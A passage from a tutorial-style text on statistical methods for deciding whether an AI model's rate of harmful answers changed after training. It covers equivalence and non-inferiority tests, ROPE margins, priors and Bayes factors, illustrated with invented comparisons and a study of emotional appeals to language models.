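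Using the wrong multiplier for a confidence interval can make frequentist and Bayesian results seem to disagree. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues compared two question-answering systems and reported a "95%" confidence interval of 1.4 to 5.7 pp for the gap in accuracy. That interval lies entirely above their 1 pp margin, while the Bayesian interval, 0.9 to 6.1 pp, does not. But they multiplied the standard error by 1.645, which gives a two-sided 90% interval. With the usual 95% multiplier of 1.96, the confidence interval is also 0.9 to 6.1 pp.

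### Showing that safety did not get worse

Often a developer wants to show only that a model has not become worse in some respect, rather than that it is unchanged. For example, a developer may have trained a model to write better code and want to check that this did not make it more willing to answer harmful requests. A fall in harmful answers would be welcome, so only a rise counts against the new version. The suitable test is a *non-inferiority test*, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not noticeably worse than an existing one.

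A non-inferiority test is one of the two one-sided tests in TOST. With a margin of 1 pp, the team tries to reject the hypothesis that the rate of harmful answers rose by 1 pp or more. For Comparison 2, the observed change is 3.3 standard errors below that margin, and the one-sided p-value is 0.0005. Comparison 2 was undecided under the interval rule, but this result is strong evidence that the training did not make safety worse by a margin that matters. Comparisons 3 and 4 also pass the test.

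Comparison 1 does not pass, with a p-value of 0.17, even though the observed rate went down. If a developer reported "no significant increase in harmful answers" based on 200 responses, the statement would be true but would show very little.

A non-inferiority test needs less data than TOST because it has only one limit to rule out. In an example by Lakens with a margin of half a standard deviation and no true difference, a 90% chance of success takes 70 people per group for a non-inferiority test and 88 for TOST. If each version of a model is tested only against the one before, ten updates that each add half a percentage point of harmful answers can all pass, even though together they add 5 percentage points. Comparing every new version with a fixed early one would catch this.

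### A p-value rule with the same verdicts

TOST can show that a change is negligible, but not that it is large. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, warn against treating a result as important because an ordinary test finds it significantly different from zero and it fails TOST. Comparison 2 meets both conditions, but a fall of less than 1 pp is still quite possible.

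They recommend *three-sided testing*, which medical statisticians introduced in 2010. It adds tests for whether the change is beyond the lower margin or beyond the upper one. In terms of confidence intervals:

- If the 95% interval lies wholly beyond one of the margins, the change is practically significant.
- If the 90% interval lies wholly within the margins, the change is practically equal to zero.
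- Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

Claims of a large change require the wider interval because a negligible change could be mistaken for a large fall or a large rise. To keep the total risk at 5%, each error may happen at most 2.5% of the time.

| Invented result | 90% confidence interval | 95% confidence interval | Three-sided verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison 1 | −7.1 to +3.1 pp | −8.0 to +4.0 pp | Inconclusive |
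| Comparison 2 | −3.8 to −0.6 pp | −4.1 to −0.3 pp | Inconclusive |
| Comparison 3 | −5.4 to −2.6 pp | −5.7 to −2.3 pp | Practically significant |
| Comparison 4 | −0.85 to −0.15 pp | −0.92 to −0.08 pp | Practically equal to zero |

All four verdicts match those of the HDI+ROPE rule. The ordinary significance test gave different verdicts on Comparisons 2 and 4 because it had no margin, and adding one removes the difference without a prior or a posterior. Much of the case for Kruschke's rule over p-values is therefore an argument for stating which changes are negligible, which can be done with either method.

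### What the posterior adds

The 95% confidence intervals for Comparisons 2 to 4 agree with the HDIs to a tenth of a percentage point. For Comparison 1 the HDI is slightly wider, from −8.5 to +4.5 pp. The flat prior has the same effect as adding one harmful and one harmless answer to each test, which is noticeable with 100 answers but not with 1,000.

P-value reasoning works even for Result 5, the test with no harmful answers in 100. A true rate of up to 3.0% would produce such a result at least 5% of the time, and that limit is almost the same as the upper end of the HDI.

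Only the posterior gives the probability of a change of a given size, such as the 89% probability of a fall of more than 1 pp in Comparison 2. The corresponding one-sided p-value, for the hypothesis that the fall was 1 pp or less, is 0.11. With flat priors and large tests, one minus such a p-value is very close to the posterior probability, which may be why misreading p-values as probabilities of hypotheses so rarely causes problems. The match fails for a change of exactly zero, because the team's posterior is continuous and so gives every single value zero probability.

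The posterior also makes it easy to answer unplanned questions. Suppose a manager asks whether the training in Comparison 2 at least halved the rate of harmful answers. The team already has 100,000 simulated pairs of "before" and "after" rates, so it counts the pairs in which the second rate is no more than half the first and finds a probability of about 12%. A frequentist can compute a confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates, but this takes a separate formula and doesn't give the probability that the rate was at least halved.

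Lakens considers the use of prior information the biggest advantage of the ROPE procedure over TOST, especially when data are scarce. If the team had seen the same training method applied to a dozen similar models, it could build that experience into the prior for Comparison 1, where 200 answers are too few to show much on their own. TOST has no way to include this knowledge. With flat priors, the team gives up this advantage and keeps only the direct probability statements and the convenience.

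### The case for long-run error rates

Defenders of p-values see it as a strength that they require no prior. If a developer runs a significance test at the 5% level on 100 updates that did not change the rate of harmful answers, it can expect about five false alarms. This holds whatever anyone believed about the updates beforehand, provided the test's assumptions about the data are correct and the sample size was fixed in advance. Checking repeatedly and stopping once the result is significant raises the error rate.

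The guarantee is even more valuable for safety claims. In a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 pp, an update that truly raises the rate by 1 pp or more will pass at most 5% of the time. A regulator could require that test of every developer without first agreeing with any of them on how trustworthy their training methods are. A developer that wants its model to pass has an incentive to choose a favourable prior, but it can't do so with TOST, which doesn't use one.

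Lakens finds no principle behind Kruschke's choice of a 95% HDI, or behind the 67%, 89% and 97% that another textbook author recommends because they are prime numbers. He sees two defensible options. Researchers can make claims from the HDI and compute how often such claims would be wrong in the long run, which makes the ROPE procedure a compromise between Bayesian and frequentist statistics. Or they can make no claims, publish the whole posterior and let readers decide.

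A Bayesian can answer that the 5% error rate describes a long series of tests, while the team has to decide about one model. The probability that an update is safe after passing a non-inferiority test need not be 95%, because it also depends on how often similar updates do harm. A prior expresses that knowledge, but a Bayesian rule does not automatically guarantee the error rate. With a flat prior and large tests, the HDI is nearly a confidence interval and has nearly the same error rates. With an informative prior, the error rates depend on how well the prior matches the truth, and the team has to simulate them.

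## Choosing how small a change is too small to matter

Three-sided testing and Kruschke's interval rule both need someone to say which changes are negligible. The invented team has used limits of ±1 pp so far without giving a reason for them. Comparison 2, in which harmful answers fell from 60 in 1,000 to 38 in 1,000, shows how much hangs on that choice. Its HDI runs from −4.1 to −0.3 pp, and any of the three verdicts is available:

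| ROPE | Where the HDI lies | Verdict on Comparison 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.2 pp | Wholly outside | Changed |
| ±1 pp | Partly inside | Undecided |
| ±5 pp | Wholly inside | Practically unchanged |

The data, prior and posterior are the same in every row, but the three ranges are not equally easy to defend. The rate before training was 6%, so a team that chose ±5 pp would be claiming that it doesn't matter whether training removed five-sixths of the harmful answers or nearly doubled them. Whether ±0.2 pp, or two answers in a thousand, is too strict depends on how many people use the model and what they ask it.

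### Working back from consequences

Kruschke's advice is to set the limits by the practical costs and benefits of the decision. For harmful answers, a team can start from the number of extra ones it would tolerate. If a model receives $N$ harmful requests over some period and the team would put up with at most $H$ additional harmful answers, the largest negligible rise is

$$\Delta = H/N.$$

With 10 million harmful requests, a rise of 0.1 pp means 10,000 more harmful answers, and the team's margin of 1 pp would allow 100,000 more. A developer that would tolerate only 1,000 more needs a margin of 0.01 pp. A far wider margin could be acceptable for an internal tool that gets fifty harmful requests a year, so the same test results can be "practically unchanged" for one user and "undecided" for another.

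Kruschke makes a similar point about his IQ example, where the ROPE was ±1.5 points. One IQ point matters little to one person, but he cites a study of 90 countries in which each extra point in a nation's average IQ was associated with $229 more economic output per head. At that rate, a 1.5-point shift corresponds to about $340 per head, which is a lot of money over a whole population.

The formula assumes that the rate measured on test prompts also holds for real requests, which may be easier or harder to refuse. It also treats all harmful answers as equally damaging, although a usable recipe for a weapon does far more damage than a clumsy phishing email. A team that tests for both would do better to set a separate ROPE for each. A narrow ROPE also requires a very large test. Even the HDI of Comparison 4, with 20,000 answers on each side, is about four times too wide to fit inside a ROPE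 of ±0.1 pp.

### Absolute and relative margins for rare behaviours

A margin of 1 pp is *absolute*, meaning it is the same whatever the starting rate. If the starting rate is 6%, rates from 5% to 7% fall within the margin. If the starting rate is 0.5%, a rise to 1.5% is also within the margin, even though the rate has tripled. A rate of 0.5% can fall by only 0.5 pp, so the verdict could never be "changed" even if training eliminated the behaviour altogether.

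A *relative* margin is a share of the starting rate. A margin of ±20% comes to ±1.2 pp at a rate of 6% and ±0.1 pp at a rate of 0.5%. Because the margin shrinks with the rate, it can be far too strict for rare behaviours. If a model's rate of harmful answers doubles from one in a million requests to two in a million, 10 million requests produce only ten more harmful answers. A relative margin also can't be calculated usefully from an observed rate of zero. After a test like Result 5, with no harmful answers in 100, 20% of the observed rate is zero.

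The number of extra harmful answers depends on the absolute change. The margin of 1 pp is too large when the starting rate is 0.5%, but a smaller absolute margin would work. Relative margins make more sense when someone can keep trying. Suppose an attacker sends the same request 100 times and each attempt succeeds independently. If the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the attacker's chance of getting at least one harmful answer nearly doubles, from about 10% to about 18%. A rise from 6.0% to 6.1% barely changes that chance, which is above 99% either way. Relative margins are also useful when the test prompts are much harder than real requests, provided that training changes the rates of harmful answers to both in roughly the same proportion.

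### Different limits for falls and rises

The ROPE's limits can be different distances from zero. A rise in harmful answers hurts people, while missing a fall mostly means the team gets less credit, so a team might count falls of up to 1 pp as negligible but only rises of up to 0.1 pp. With that ROPE, from −1 to +0.1 pp, Comparison 4 is still "practically unchanged", because its HDI runs from −0.9 to −0.1 pp. With a ROPE of ±0.1 pp, the verdict would be "undecided". The team can therefore be strict about rises without needing a larger test, as long as the data indicate a fall.

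Removing the ROPE's lower limit turns the rule into a Bayesian version of the non-inferiority test. But every fall then gets the same verdict, however large, so a one-sided ROPE suits a check for side effects but not a test of whether safety training worked.

Limits on both sides are appropriate when a shift in either direction is a fault. For example, an irrelevant appeal to sympathy should not make a model that screens loan applications more lenient or more severe.

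### Limits from regulators and custom

Drug regulators have long set such margins. A generic drug counts as *bioequivalent* to the original if the body absorbs about the same amount of it. Under US guidance, the ratio of the two drugs' average absorption should lie between 0.8 and 1.25. These limits are symmetrical as ratios, since 1 divided by 0.8 is 1.25, so it doesn't matter which average is divided by the other. According to Kruschke, equivalence tests in industry use margins of about ±20% for moderate risks, ±5% to ±10% for high risks and up to ±50% for low risks.

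A convention from non-inferiority trials is easier to transfer to AI testing than the 20% figure, whose justification doesn't carry over. Researchers take the lower end of the interval for the current treatment's benefit over a placebo, and allow a new treatment to lose at most half of that benefit. In Comparison 3, the 95% confidence interval puts the fall at 2.3 pp or more, so a later update could raise the rate by at most about 1.1 pp. Poor data make this margin stricter, as they should. Comparison 1's interval includes zero, so no benefit is established and the convention allows no loss.

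AI systems have at least one customary threshold. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) compared classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories, and treated differences in accuracy of less than 1 pp as negligible. They call this a "sensible default" and add that no limits are uniquely correct. They argue that a small advantage in a test may vanish in use, because the data shift over time and the training sample may have been biased. That is a good reason not to switch to a classifier that is 0.5 pp better, but a poor reason to ignore a 0.5 pp rise in harmful answers, since conditions in use could just as well make the rise bigger.

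### Half of a small effect

When nobody can say how much harm a change would do, Kruschke uses a convention from psychology, which he stresses is a last resort. Jacob Cohen proposed calling a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two averages "small", and Kruschke halves this to get a ROPE of ±0.1 standard deviations.

Software makes the last resort easy to use. *Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, a documentation page for the popular statistics package bayestestR, describes this range as a possible default, but warns that any ROPE is arbitrary to some degree and that the result depends on the units of measurement. The page's examples use a range from −0.1 to 0.1. An analyst who enters behaviour rates as fractions, with 6% as 0.06, and copies that range will get a ROPE of ±10 pp. All four of the team's comparisons would then be judged "practically unchanged", including the one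 in which two-thirds of the harmful answers disappeared.

The convention works badly for rare behaviours even with the units right. For an answer that is either harmful or not, the standard deviation at a rate $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the limits are

$$\pm 0.1\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

This gives a margin of ±5 pp at a rate of 50% and ±2.4 pp at 6%. The narrower margin makes even Comparison 3 "undecided", because its HDI reaches −2.3 pp, which is inside the margin. Below a rate of about 1%, the margin is larger than the rate, so a behaviour could double in frequency or disappear without counting as a change. The fallback is unusable at these low rates, which safety tests often measure.

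### The smallest effect the sample could detect

Lakens has suggested that researchers who can't name a smallest effect of interest might derive one from their resources. The largest sample they are willing to collect determines the smallest effect they have a good chance of detecting, and by settling for that sample they imply that they don't care about smaller effects.

For the team, the results would be perverse. If a "good chance" means 80% with an ordinary significance test, two tests of 100 answers can detect a rise from 6% only if it is about 13 pp or more. With a ROPE of ±13 pp, Comparison 1, which has the worst data in the set, is "practically unchanged", although its HDI includes both a fall of 8 pp and a rise of 4 pp. Comparison 4, which has the best data, can detect a rise of about 0.6 pp, but with a ROPE of ±0.6 pp it is "undecided".

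Kruschke objects that a falling object lands just as hard when measured with a cruder instrument, and that a new drug does not become more equivalent to an old one because its trial was smaller. He also points out that a moderately sized study with a narrow ROPE can be worth doing even if it is inconclusive, because researchers may later combine it with other studies to get a precise answer.

The calculation is still worth reporting, as in Kaplan's test of 35 harmful requests. But it describes the test and gives no reason to think a shift too small for the test to detect is harmless.

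### How one study defended ±3 percentage points

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested whether emotional appeals sway language models that make rule-bound decisions. They gave eight models invented cases with explicit rules: loan applications, emergency patients who might need priority, and students appealing their grades. Each case included either an emotional plea or a neutral text of about the same length, neither of which was relevant under the rules. Pooled over all models, the approval rate was 0.1 pp lower with the pleas, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4 pp. The interval lay inside a ROPE of ±3 pp, and they concluded that the effect was practically zero.

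Unlike most users of a ROPE, Chun and Elkins say where their limits come from. They argue that ±3 pp is conservative compared with what institutions already tolerate:

- In lending, they say, the US consumer finance regulator sets its thresholds for discriminatory impact at differences of 4% to 5% in approval rates.
- In emergency triage, about 5% disagreement between raters is acceptable.
- In grading, rounding policies usually cover bands of ±2% to ±3%.

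They cite no source for these figures. Even if the figures are all right, some support the limit much better than others. The lending figure is at least a difference in approval rates, but it marks the point at which a regulator begins to suspect discrimination, and smaller differences may still do harm.

The triage figure measures how often two nurses disagree, whereas a 3 pp shift in the approval rate is a net change in one direction. Two nurses could disagree about 5% of patients and still send equal numbers to the front of the queue. The figure comparable to the nurses' disagreement is how often a model's decision differed between the emotional and neutral versions of a case. Chun and Elkins report that this happened in 194 of 6,734 pairs (2.9%), with slightly more switches towards refusal than towards approval.

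The grading figure concerns marks on a piece of work, such as rounding 69% up to 70%, and has nothing to do with how many appeals a university grants. It also undercuts the claim that ±3 pp is conservative, since ±3 pp is at the wide end of that band.

The pooled result still holds, because its interval would also fit inside ±2 pp. The results for single models and variants are less secure. Chun and Elkins treat intervals that "fall within or overlap" the ROPE as evidence of practically zero effects, but under the interval rule, an interval that only partly overlaps the ROPE is "undecided". For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the interval ran from −4.5 to −0.5 pp. In the hardest variant, which dropped the rules against considering personal stories and put the plea among the facts of the case, the pooled interval ran from −1.1 to +5.8 pp. Chun and Elkins call that result "within the ROPE",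 but only the estimate of +2.4 pp falls inside it.

They later added immigration cases. The pooled shift was +0.8 pp, with an interval from +0.4 to +1.1 pp, again well inside the ROPE. But for Llama-3-8B, another small open model, the shift was +6.1 pp with an interval from +3.2 to +8.7 pp. That lies wholly outside the ROPE, so the verdict for this model is "changed". An institution that planned to use Llama-3-8B would be badly served by the pooled verdict. (All these are confidence intervals computed by resampling the data, not HDIs, but the comparison with the ROPE works in the same way.)

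### Why the limits come before the data

Once the team has seen the HDI for Comparison 2, it can choose the margin that gives the verdict it wants. Someone who wants to show that the training worked will find good reasons for ±0.2 pp, while someone who wants to skip a new safety review will find them for ±5 pp. This can happen without dishonesty, because knowing the result makes some arguments look better than they did before.

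Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, work through the extreme case. Suppose that a researcher computes a 90% confidence interval and then sets the margin just beyond whichever end is further from zero:

$$\Delta = \max(|\text{lower end}|, |\text{upper end}|) + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny amount. An interval from −0.2 to 0.5 leads to a margin of 0.51, and the result is "equivalent". So is every other result, whatever the truth. In less extreme cases the error rate rises with the correlation between the margin and the data. The test keeps its promised error rate if the two are independent, and a limit that the team writes down before testing is certain to be.

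European drug regulators apply a milder rule, which Campbell and Gustafson quote. If a trial planned with limits of 0.80 and 1.25 yields an interval from 0.90 to 1.15, the company may claim the narrower range, but if the interval runs from 0.75 to 1.20, it may not widen its limits to fit. Campbell and Gustafson object that a company could always announce the widest limits regulators would accept and tighten them afterwards.

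A limit announced in advance can still be a poor one. Two large trials compared ximelagatran, a blood thinner, with the standard drug warfarin. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a difference of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and similar events, and both trials met that limit. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then judged the limit too generous. The agency refused approval, partly for that reason and partly because of possible liver damage.

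The FDA has also accepted a margin that a company had not declared before its trial. The maker of an inhaled insulin had planned only to show that its product was better than the alternative, and failed. A reviewer then applied the usual margin for insulins, 0.4 points on a measure of blood sugar, and found that the product was not inferior. The trial's data could not have influenced this margin, because the field had settled on it long before. An agreed margin for a standard set of harmful requests would likewise prevent AI developers from choosing one to suit their results. Until there is one, a team can record its own margin and the reasons for it before each test, and keep that margin for later updates unless the use of the model changes.

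### Reporting the verdict for a range of widths

Readers may reject the team's limits no matter how early it chose them. Corani and colleagues suggest that anyone unsure of the ROPE should show how the result varies with its width. In one of their examples, a significance test found a significant difference between two nearly identical classifiers over 54 data sets, while the Bayesian analysis found them practically equivalent with a probability close to 1. Halving the ROPE to ±0.5 percentage points did not change that probability.

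For the interval rule, the full range of verdicts fits in a short table. With symmetrical limits, the two ends of the HDI determine where the verdict switches:

| Invented result | "Changed" if the limits are | "Undecided" if the limits are | "Practically unchanged" if the limits are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison 1 | Never | Up to ±8.5 pp | Wider than ±8.5 pp |
| Comparison 2 | Narrower than ±0.3 pp | ±0.3 to ±4.1 pp | Wider than ±4.1 pp |
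| Comparison 3 | Narrower than ±2.3 pp | ±2.3 to ±5.7 pp | Wider than ±5.7 pp |
| Comparison 4 | Narrower than ±0.1 pp | ±0.1 to ±0.9 pp | Wider than ±0.9 pp |

The verdict on Comparison 3 would still be "changed" if the team doubled its limits, but the verdict on Comparison 4 becomes "undecided" if the limits narrow slightly, from ±1 pp to ±0.8 pp. The team can also report the posterior probability that the change lies within the ROPE, which varies gradually with the limits instead of switching abruptly as the verdict does. For Comparison 2, this probability is about 1% at ±0.2 pp, 11% at ±1 pp, 80% at ±3 pp and more than 99% at ±5 pp.

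*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) argues that researchers can rarely justify a fixed limit, or margin, and should instead report the smallest one that their data support. In a two-sided comparison like the team's, this is the margin in Campbell and Gustafson's extreme case, without the $\epsilon$. However, the researcher says only that the change is smaller than this margin, with 95% confidence, and doesn't declare equivalence. For Comparison 4 the margin is 0.85 pp. A manager whose chatbot receives a million harmful requests a week can conclude that the change amounts to fewer than 8,500 answers a week in either direction, and can decide whether that number matters without relying on anyone else's limit.

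Critics reply that such a bound is fit only for exploration. If a team used the bound from one study as the margin for an identical second study, the second would confirm equivalence only about half the time. Koobs and Koning answer that nobody needs to run that test, and that the report should be judged by how useful it is to the person deciding. They also address a second problem, which is that an ordinary 95% guarantee fails if readers look up the bound at several confidence levels and pick the one they like. They solve it with *e-values*, which measure evidence against a hypothesis and average at most 1 when that hypothesis is true. From these they build a curve of bounds whose guarantee holds on average even if the reader chooses a point on it after seeing the data.

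They accept that a fixed margin is still right when the loss depends only on which side of a line the true change falls. Some release decisions come close to this, such as when a contract or regulator caps the rise in harmful answers at 0.5 pp. In other cases the bound is more informative, but it shows only how large the change might be. The bound is 5.4 pp for Comparison 3 and 3.8 pp for Comparison 2, but readers need both ends of each interval to see that Comparison 3 rules out a negligible fall and Comparison 2 does not.

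## How the prior changes the verdict

So far, the invented comparisons have been judged using flat priors. A team with other expectations would get a different posterior and sometimes a different verdict. How much the prior matters depends mainly on how precise the test is.

To see this, put a prior directly on the change. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero with standard deviation $\tau$. If the test shows a change $d$ with standard error $s$, the posterior is approximately normal too, with

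$$\text{mean} = w\,d, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = s\sqrt{w}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

The quantity $w$ is the weight given to the data, and the remaining weight pulls the estimate towards zero. With a $\tau$ of 10 pp, the team assumes little about the size of the change before testing. With a $\tau$ of 1 pp, the team is about 95% sure before testing that the change is less than 2 pp in either direction.

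| Invented result | Weight of data, τ = 10 pp | 95% HDI | Weight of data, τ = 1 pp | 95% HDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison 1 | 91% | −7.6 to +3.9 pp | 10% | −2.1 to +1.7 pp |
| Comparison 2 | 99% | −4.1 to −0.3 pp | 52% | −2.5 to +0.2 pp |
| Comparison 3 | 99% | −5.7 to −2.3 pp | 57% | −3.6 to −1.0 pp |
| Comparison 4 | Over 99.9% | −0.9 to −0.1 pp | 96% | −0.9 to −0.1 pp |

Comparison 4, with 20,000 answers on each side, gives the same interval under both priors. In Comparison 1, the narrow prior accounts for nine-tenths of the posterior estimate, so the tighter interval mostly reflects what the team already believed. The narrow prior moves even Comparison 3, the clearest change in the set, to the edge of the ±1 pp ROPE.

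With a ROPE of ±0.2 pp, the wide prior gives a verdict of "changed" on Comparison 2, while the narrow one gives "undecided". The verdict switches at a $\tau$ of about 3.1 pp, and a reasonable person could hold a prior on either side of that value.

### A test with no harmful answers

Priors also matter when a behaviour is so rare that it never appears in the test. In Result 5, the model gave no harmful answers to 100 prompts. Suppose the team treats any rate below 2% as practically zero. The flat prior gives an HDI from 0% to 2.9%, so the verdict is "undecided".

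A common alternative is the *Jeffreys prior*. For a rate, it is the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which is denser near 0% and 100% than in the middle. With this prior, the HDI runs from 0% to 1.9%, and the verdict becomes "practically zero".

Both priors are standard choices for representing a lack of prior knowledge, but the flat prior gives a 2% probability to rates below 2%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 9%. After the test, those probabilities are 87% and 96%, so only the Jeffreys result exceeds the conventional 95% threshold. Testing 48 more prompts would be more useful than debating which prior is right. If the model refused all of those too, the whole HDI would also be below 2% under the flat prior.

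### What flat priors assume

Two independent flat priors look neutral, but they imply a strong opinion about the change. The prior probability that two such rates differ by less than 1 pp is

$$1 - 0.99^2 \approx 2\%.$$

The prior puts half its probability on differences of more than 29 percentage points, which hardly anyone expects from a round of safety training. Treating the two rates as independent makes this worse, because if the team knew the old rate was 6%, it would still have to assign a prior probability of 94% to training having raised it.

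*A Puzzle of Proportions* (Dablander, Huth and colleagues, 2021) recommends a prior that links the two rates. It is defined on their *log odds*, the logarithm of a rate divided by one minus the rate. One normal prior covers the average of the two log odds, and another covers the difference between them. A rise from 5% to 10% is much larger on this scale than a rise from 50% to 55%, so the prior gives more weight to small absolute differences when both rates are low.

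The default settings, with both priors centred on zero and a standard deviation of 1, still give odd results for rare behaviours. Given an old rate of 6%, they imply a median of about 16% for the new rate, because the prior on the average is centred on a rate of 50%. The more general version in *Causally Sound Priors for Binary Experiments* (2023) lets the user set that centre, and a safety team would want it near the rates it usually sees.

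None of this did much damage to the HDIs for Comparisons 2 to 4.

### Priors from earlier versions

A team that has tested many versions of a model knows more than any default prior does. It can use the knowledge in two ways. The settings of a Beta prior act like counts, so results from an earlier version can enter as if they were extra answers. Or the team can look at how far earlier updates moved the rate and use that spread as the prior for the next change. (A hierarchical model can estimate the spread along with everything else.)

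Either method assumes that the new version resembles the old ones, which is what the test is supposed to check. In another invented case, an earlier version gave 2 harmful answers in 400 and the new one gives 5 in 100. If the old answers count in full, on top of a flat prior, the estimate for the new version is 1.6%, with an HDI from 0.6% to 2.7%. That interval excludes the 5% that the team observed. If the old answers count at a tenth of their weight, the estimate is 4.4%.

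The risk that the prior will hide a real change is greatest after a long period of small changes. Suppose that past updates typically moved the rate of harmful answers by 0.3 pp, so the team uses a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 pp. Then an update goes wrong, and harmful answers rise from 60 in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000. The p-value is 0.001, and with flat priors the verdict is "changed". With the team's prior, the HDI runs from −0.3 to +0.8 pp, which is wholly inside the ROPE of ±1 pp, so the verdict is "practically unchanged".

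The problem is the prior, not the calculation. Under a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.3 pp, a rise of 4 pp is more than 13 standard deviations from the mean and so practically impossible. No number of updates with little change justifies that much certainty about the next one. A safer prior allows for breaks, meaning unusually large changes. The team could give a 90% probability to a routine update, keeping the 0.3 pp standard deviation, and 10% to a break, with a standard deviation of 10 pp. The posterior probability of a rise of more than 1 pp is then about 68%, so the verdict is "undecided" and the sensible response would be to run more tests before release.

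### Bayes factors

Priors have an even larger effect on the main Bayesian alternative to the interval rule. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

$$\mathrm{BF} = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \text{change})}{p(\text{data} \mid \text{no change})}.$$

The posterior odds of the two hypotheses are their prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor. Dablander and colleagues cite a rough convention in which a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate and more than 10 is strong.

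"No change" makes a definite prediction, but "change" could mean a fall of 0.1 pp or of 5 pp. The top line is therefore an average over all possible changes, weighted by the prior. A prior that spreads its probability over huge changes that didn't happen lowers this average. Comparison 2 shows the effect:

| Prior standard deviation | 95% HDI | Verdict (ROPE ±0.2 pp) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
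| 1 pp | −2.5 to +0.2 pp | Undecided | 2.7 to 1 for a change |
| 2 pp | −3.5 to −0.1 pp | Undecided | 3.6 to 1 for a change |
| 5 pp | −4.0 to −0.3 pp | Changed | 2.3 to 1 for a change |
| 10 pp | −4.1 to −0.3 pp | Changed | 1.3 to 1 for a change |
| 20 pp | −4.1 to −0.3 pp | Changed | 1.5 to 1 for no change |
| 40 pp | −4.1 to −0.3 pp | Changed | 3.1 to 1 for no change |

Once the prior is moderately wide, widening it further barely changes the interval but continues to change the Bayes factor. With a prior width of 40 percentage points, the interval rule gives a verdict of "changed", while the Bayes factor favours no change.

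*How to choose between different Bayesian posterior indices for hypothesis testing* (Kelter, 2020) describes a shortcut, the *Savage–Dickey ratio*, that explains why a wider prior favours zero change. The Bayes factor in favour of zero change equals the posterior density at zero divided by the prior density at zero. When the prior standard deviation goes from 10 to 40 percentage points, the posterior density at zero stays at about 0.031 per percentage point, but the prior density there drops from 0.040 to 0.010 because the same total probability covers a range four times as wide. The Bayes factor therefore roughly quadruples on the same data. *Blending the New Statistics with Mixture Modeling* (Kelter, 2019) points out that more data do not remove this effect. Once a prior is wide, doubling its width about halves the Bayes factor in favour of a change at any sample size.

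Independent flat priors have nearly the same effect as a 40 pp prior, which may seem absurdly wide for a behaviour that starts at 6%. In Comparison 2, the flat priors give 3.1 to 1 in favour of no change, while the default log-odds prior gives roughly 2 to 1 in favour of a change. The HDIs under these two priors differ by only about 0.1 pp at either end.

Dablander and colleagues found the same pattern in medicine. In a large trial of aspirin, 26 of 11,034 people on a placebo had a fatal heart attack, against 10 of 11,037 on aspirin. Independent flat priors gave a Bayes factor of about 20 to 1 for no effect, but the log-odds prior gave about 5 to 1 for an effect. They also reanalysed 39 comparisons that a leading medical journal had reported as showing no effect. The median Bayes factor for no effect was 12.3 with flat priors and 4.8 with the log-odds prior, and the results differed most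 when rates were very low or very high. The intervals for the size of the effect were very similar under both choices of prior.

### Lindley's paradox

Jeffreys noted the underlying conflict in 1939, and the statistician Dennis Lindley described it in 1957. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) distinguishes two readings of it. In one, the Bayes factor increasingly favours "no change" as the prior under "change" gets wider, whatever the data. The lower rows of the table show this effect.

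In the other reading, the p-value and the prior stay fixed while the sample grows, and the Bayes factor favours no change more and more strongly, without limit. Comparisons 2 and 4 have almost the same p-value, but with a prior standard deviation of 10 pp, the Bayes factor favours a change by 1.3 to 1 in Comparison 2 and no change by 3 to 1 in Comparison 4. If a test with two million answers on each side had the same p-value as Comparison 4, the observed fall would be only about 0.05 pp, and the Bayes factor would favour no change by about 30 to 1.

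In a huge test, a fall of 0.05 percentage points is hard to explain if the true change is zero, but even harder to explain if the true change is a random draw from a distribution in which most changes are several percentage points. A p-value reflects only the first of these facts, so the method in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (2026) needs the sample size as well as the p-value to approximate a Bayes factor.

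*50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that replacing exact zero with a range removes the conflict, because a single prior can then cover both hypotheses. The HDI for the two-million-answer test would exclude zero but lie far inside a ROPE of ±1 pp. Under the interval rule, the model would be "practically unchanged", which is also the sensible reading of the Bayes factor.

### How the interval rule and Bayes factors are connected

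The two methods turn out to use the same ingredients. Liao, Midya and Berg (2019), in *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, consider Bayes factors that compare a change outside the ROPE with one inside it. The interval rule starts from a single prior for the change. Cutting that prior at the limits of the ROPE produces one prior for changes inside and one for changes outside. It also fixes the prior odds, which are the probability outside divided by the probability inside. Liao and colleagues prove that

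$$\mathrm{BF} = \frac{P(\text{outside} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{inside} \mid \text{data})} \bigg/ \frac{P(\text{outside})}{P(\text{inside})}.$$

A team that has already simulated the posterior can therefore get this Bayes factor by counting the draws on each side of the limits and dividing by the prior odds. For Comparison 2 and a ROPE of ±1 pp, the results are:

| Prior standard deviation | Probability inside ROPE before test | Probability inside ROPE after test | Bayes factor |
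|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pp | 68% | 42% | 3.0 to 1 for outside |
| 10 pp | 8% | 11% | 1.4 to 1 for inside |
| 40 pp | 2% | 11% | 5.8 to 1 for inside |

Widening the prior makes the "outside" hypothesis predict the data worse, which raises the posterior probability inside the ROPE. It also moves prior probability out of the ROPE, which lowers that posterior probability. The two effects almost cancel, so the posterior probability inside the ROPE stays at 11%. Liao and colleagues call this the "apparent greater robustness" of the ROPE procedure.

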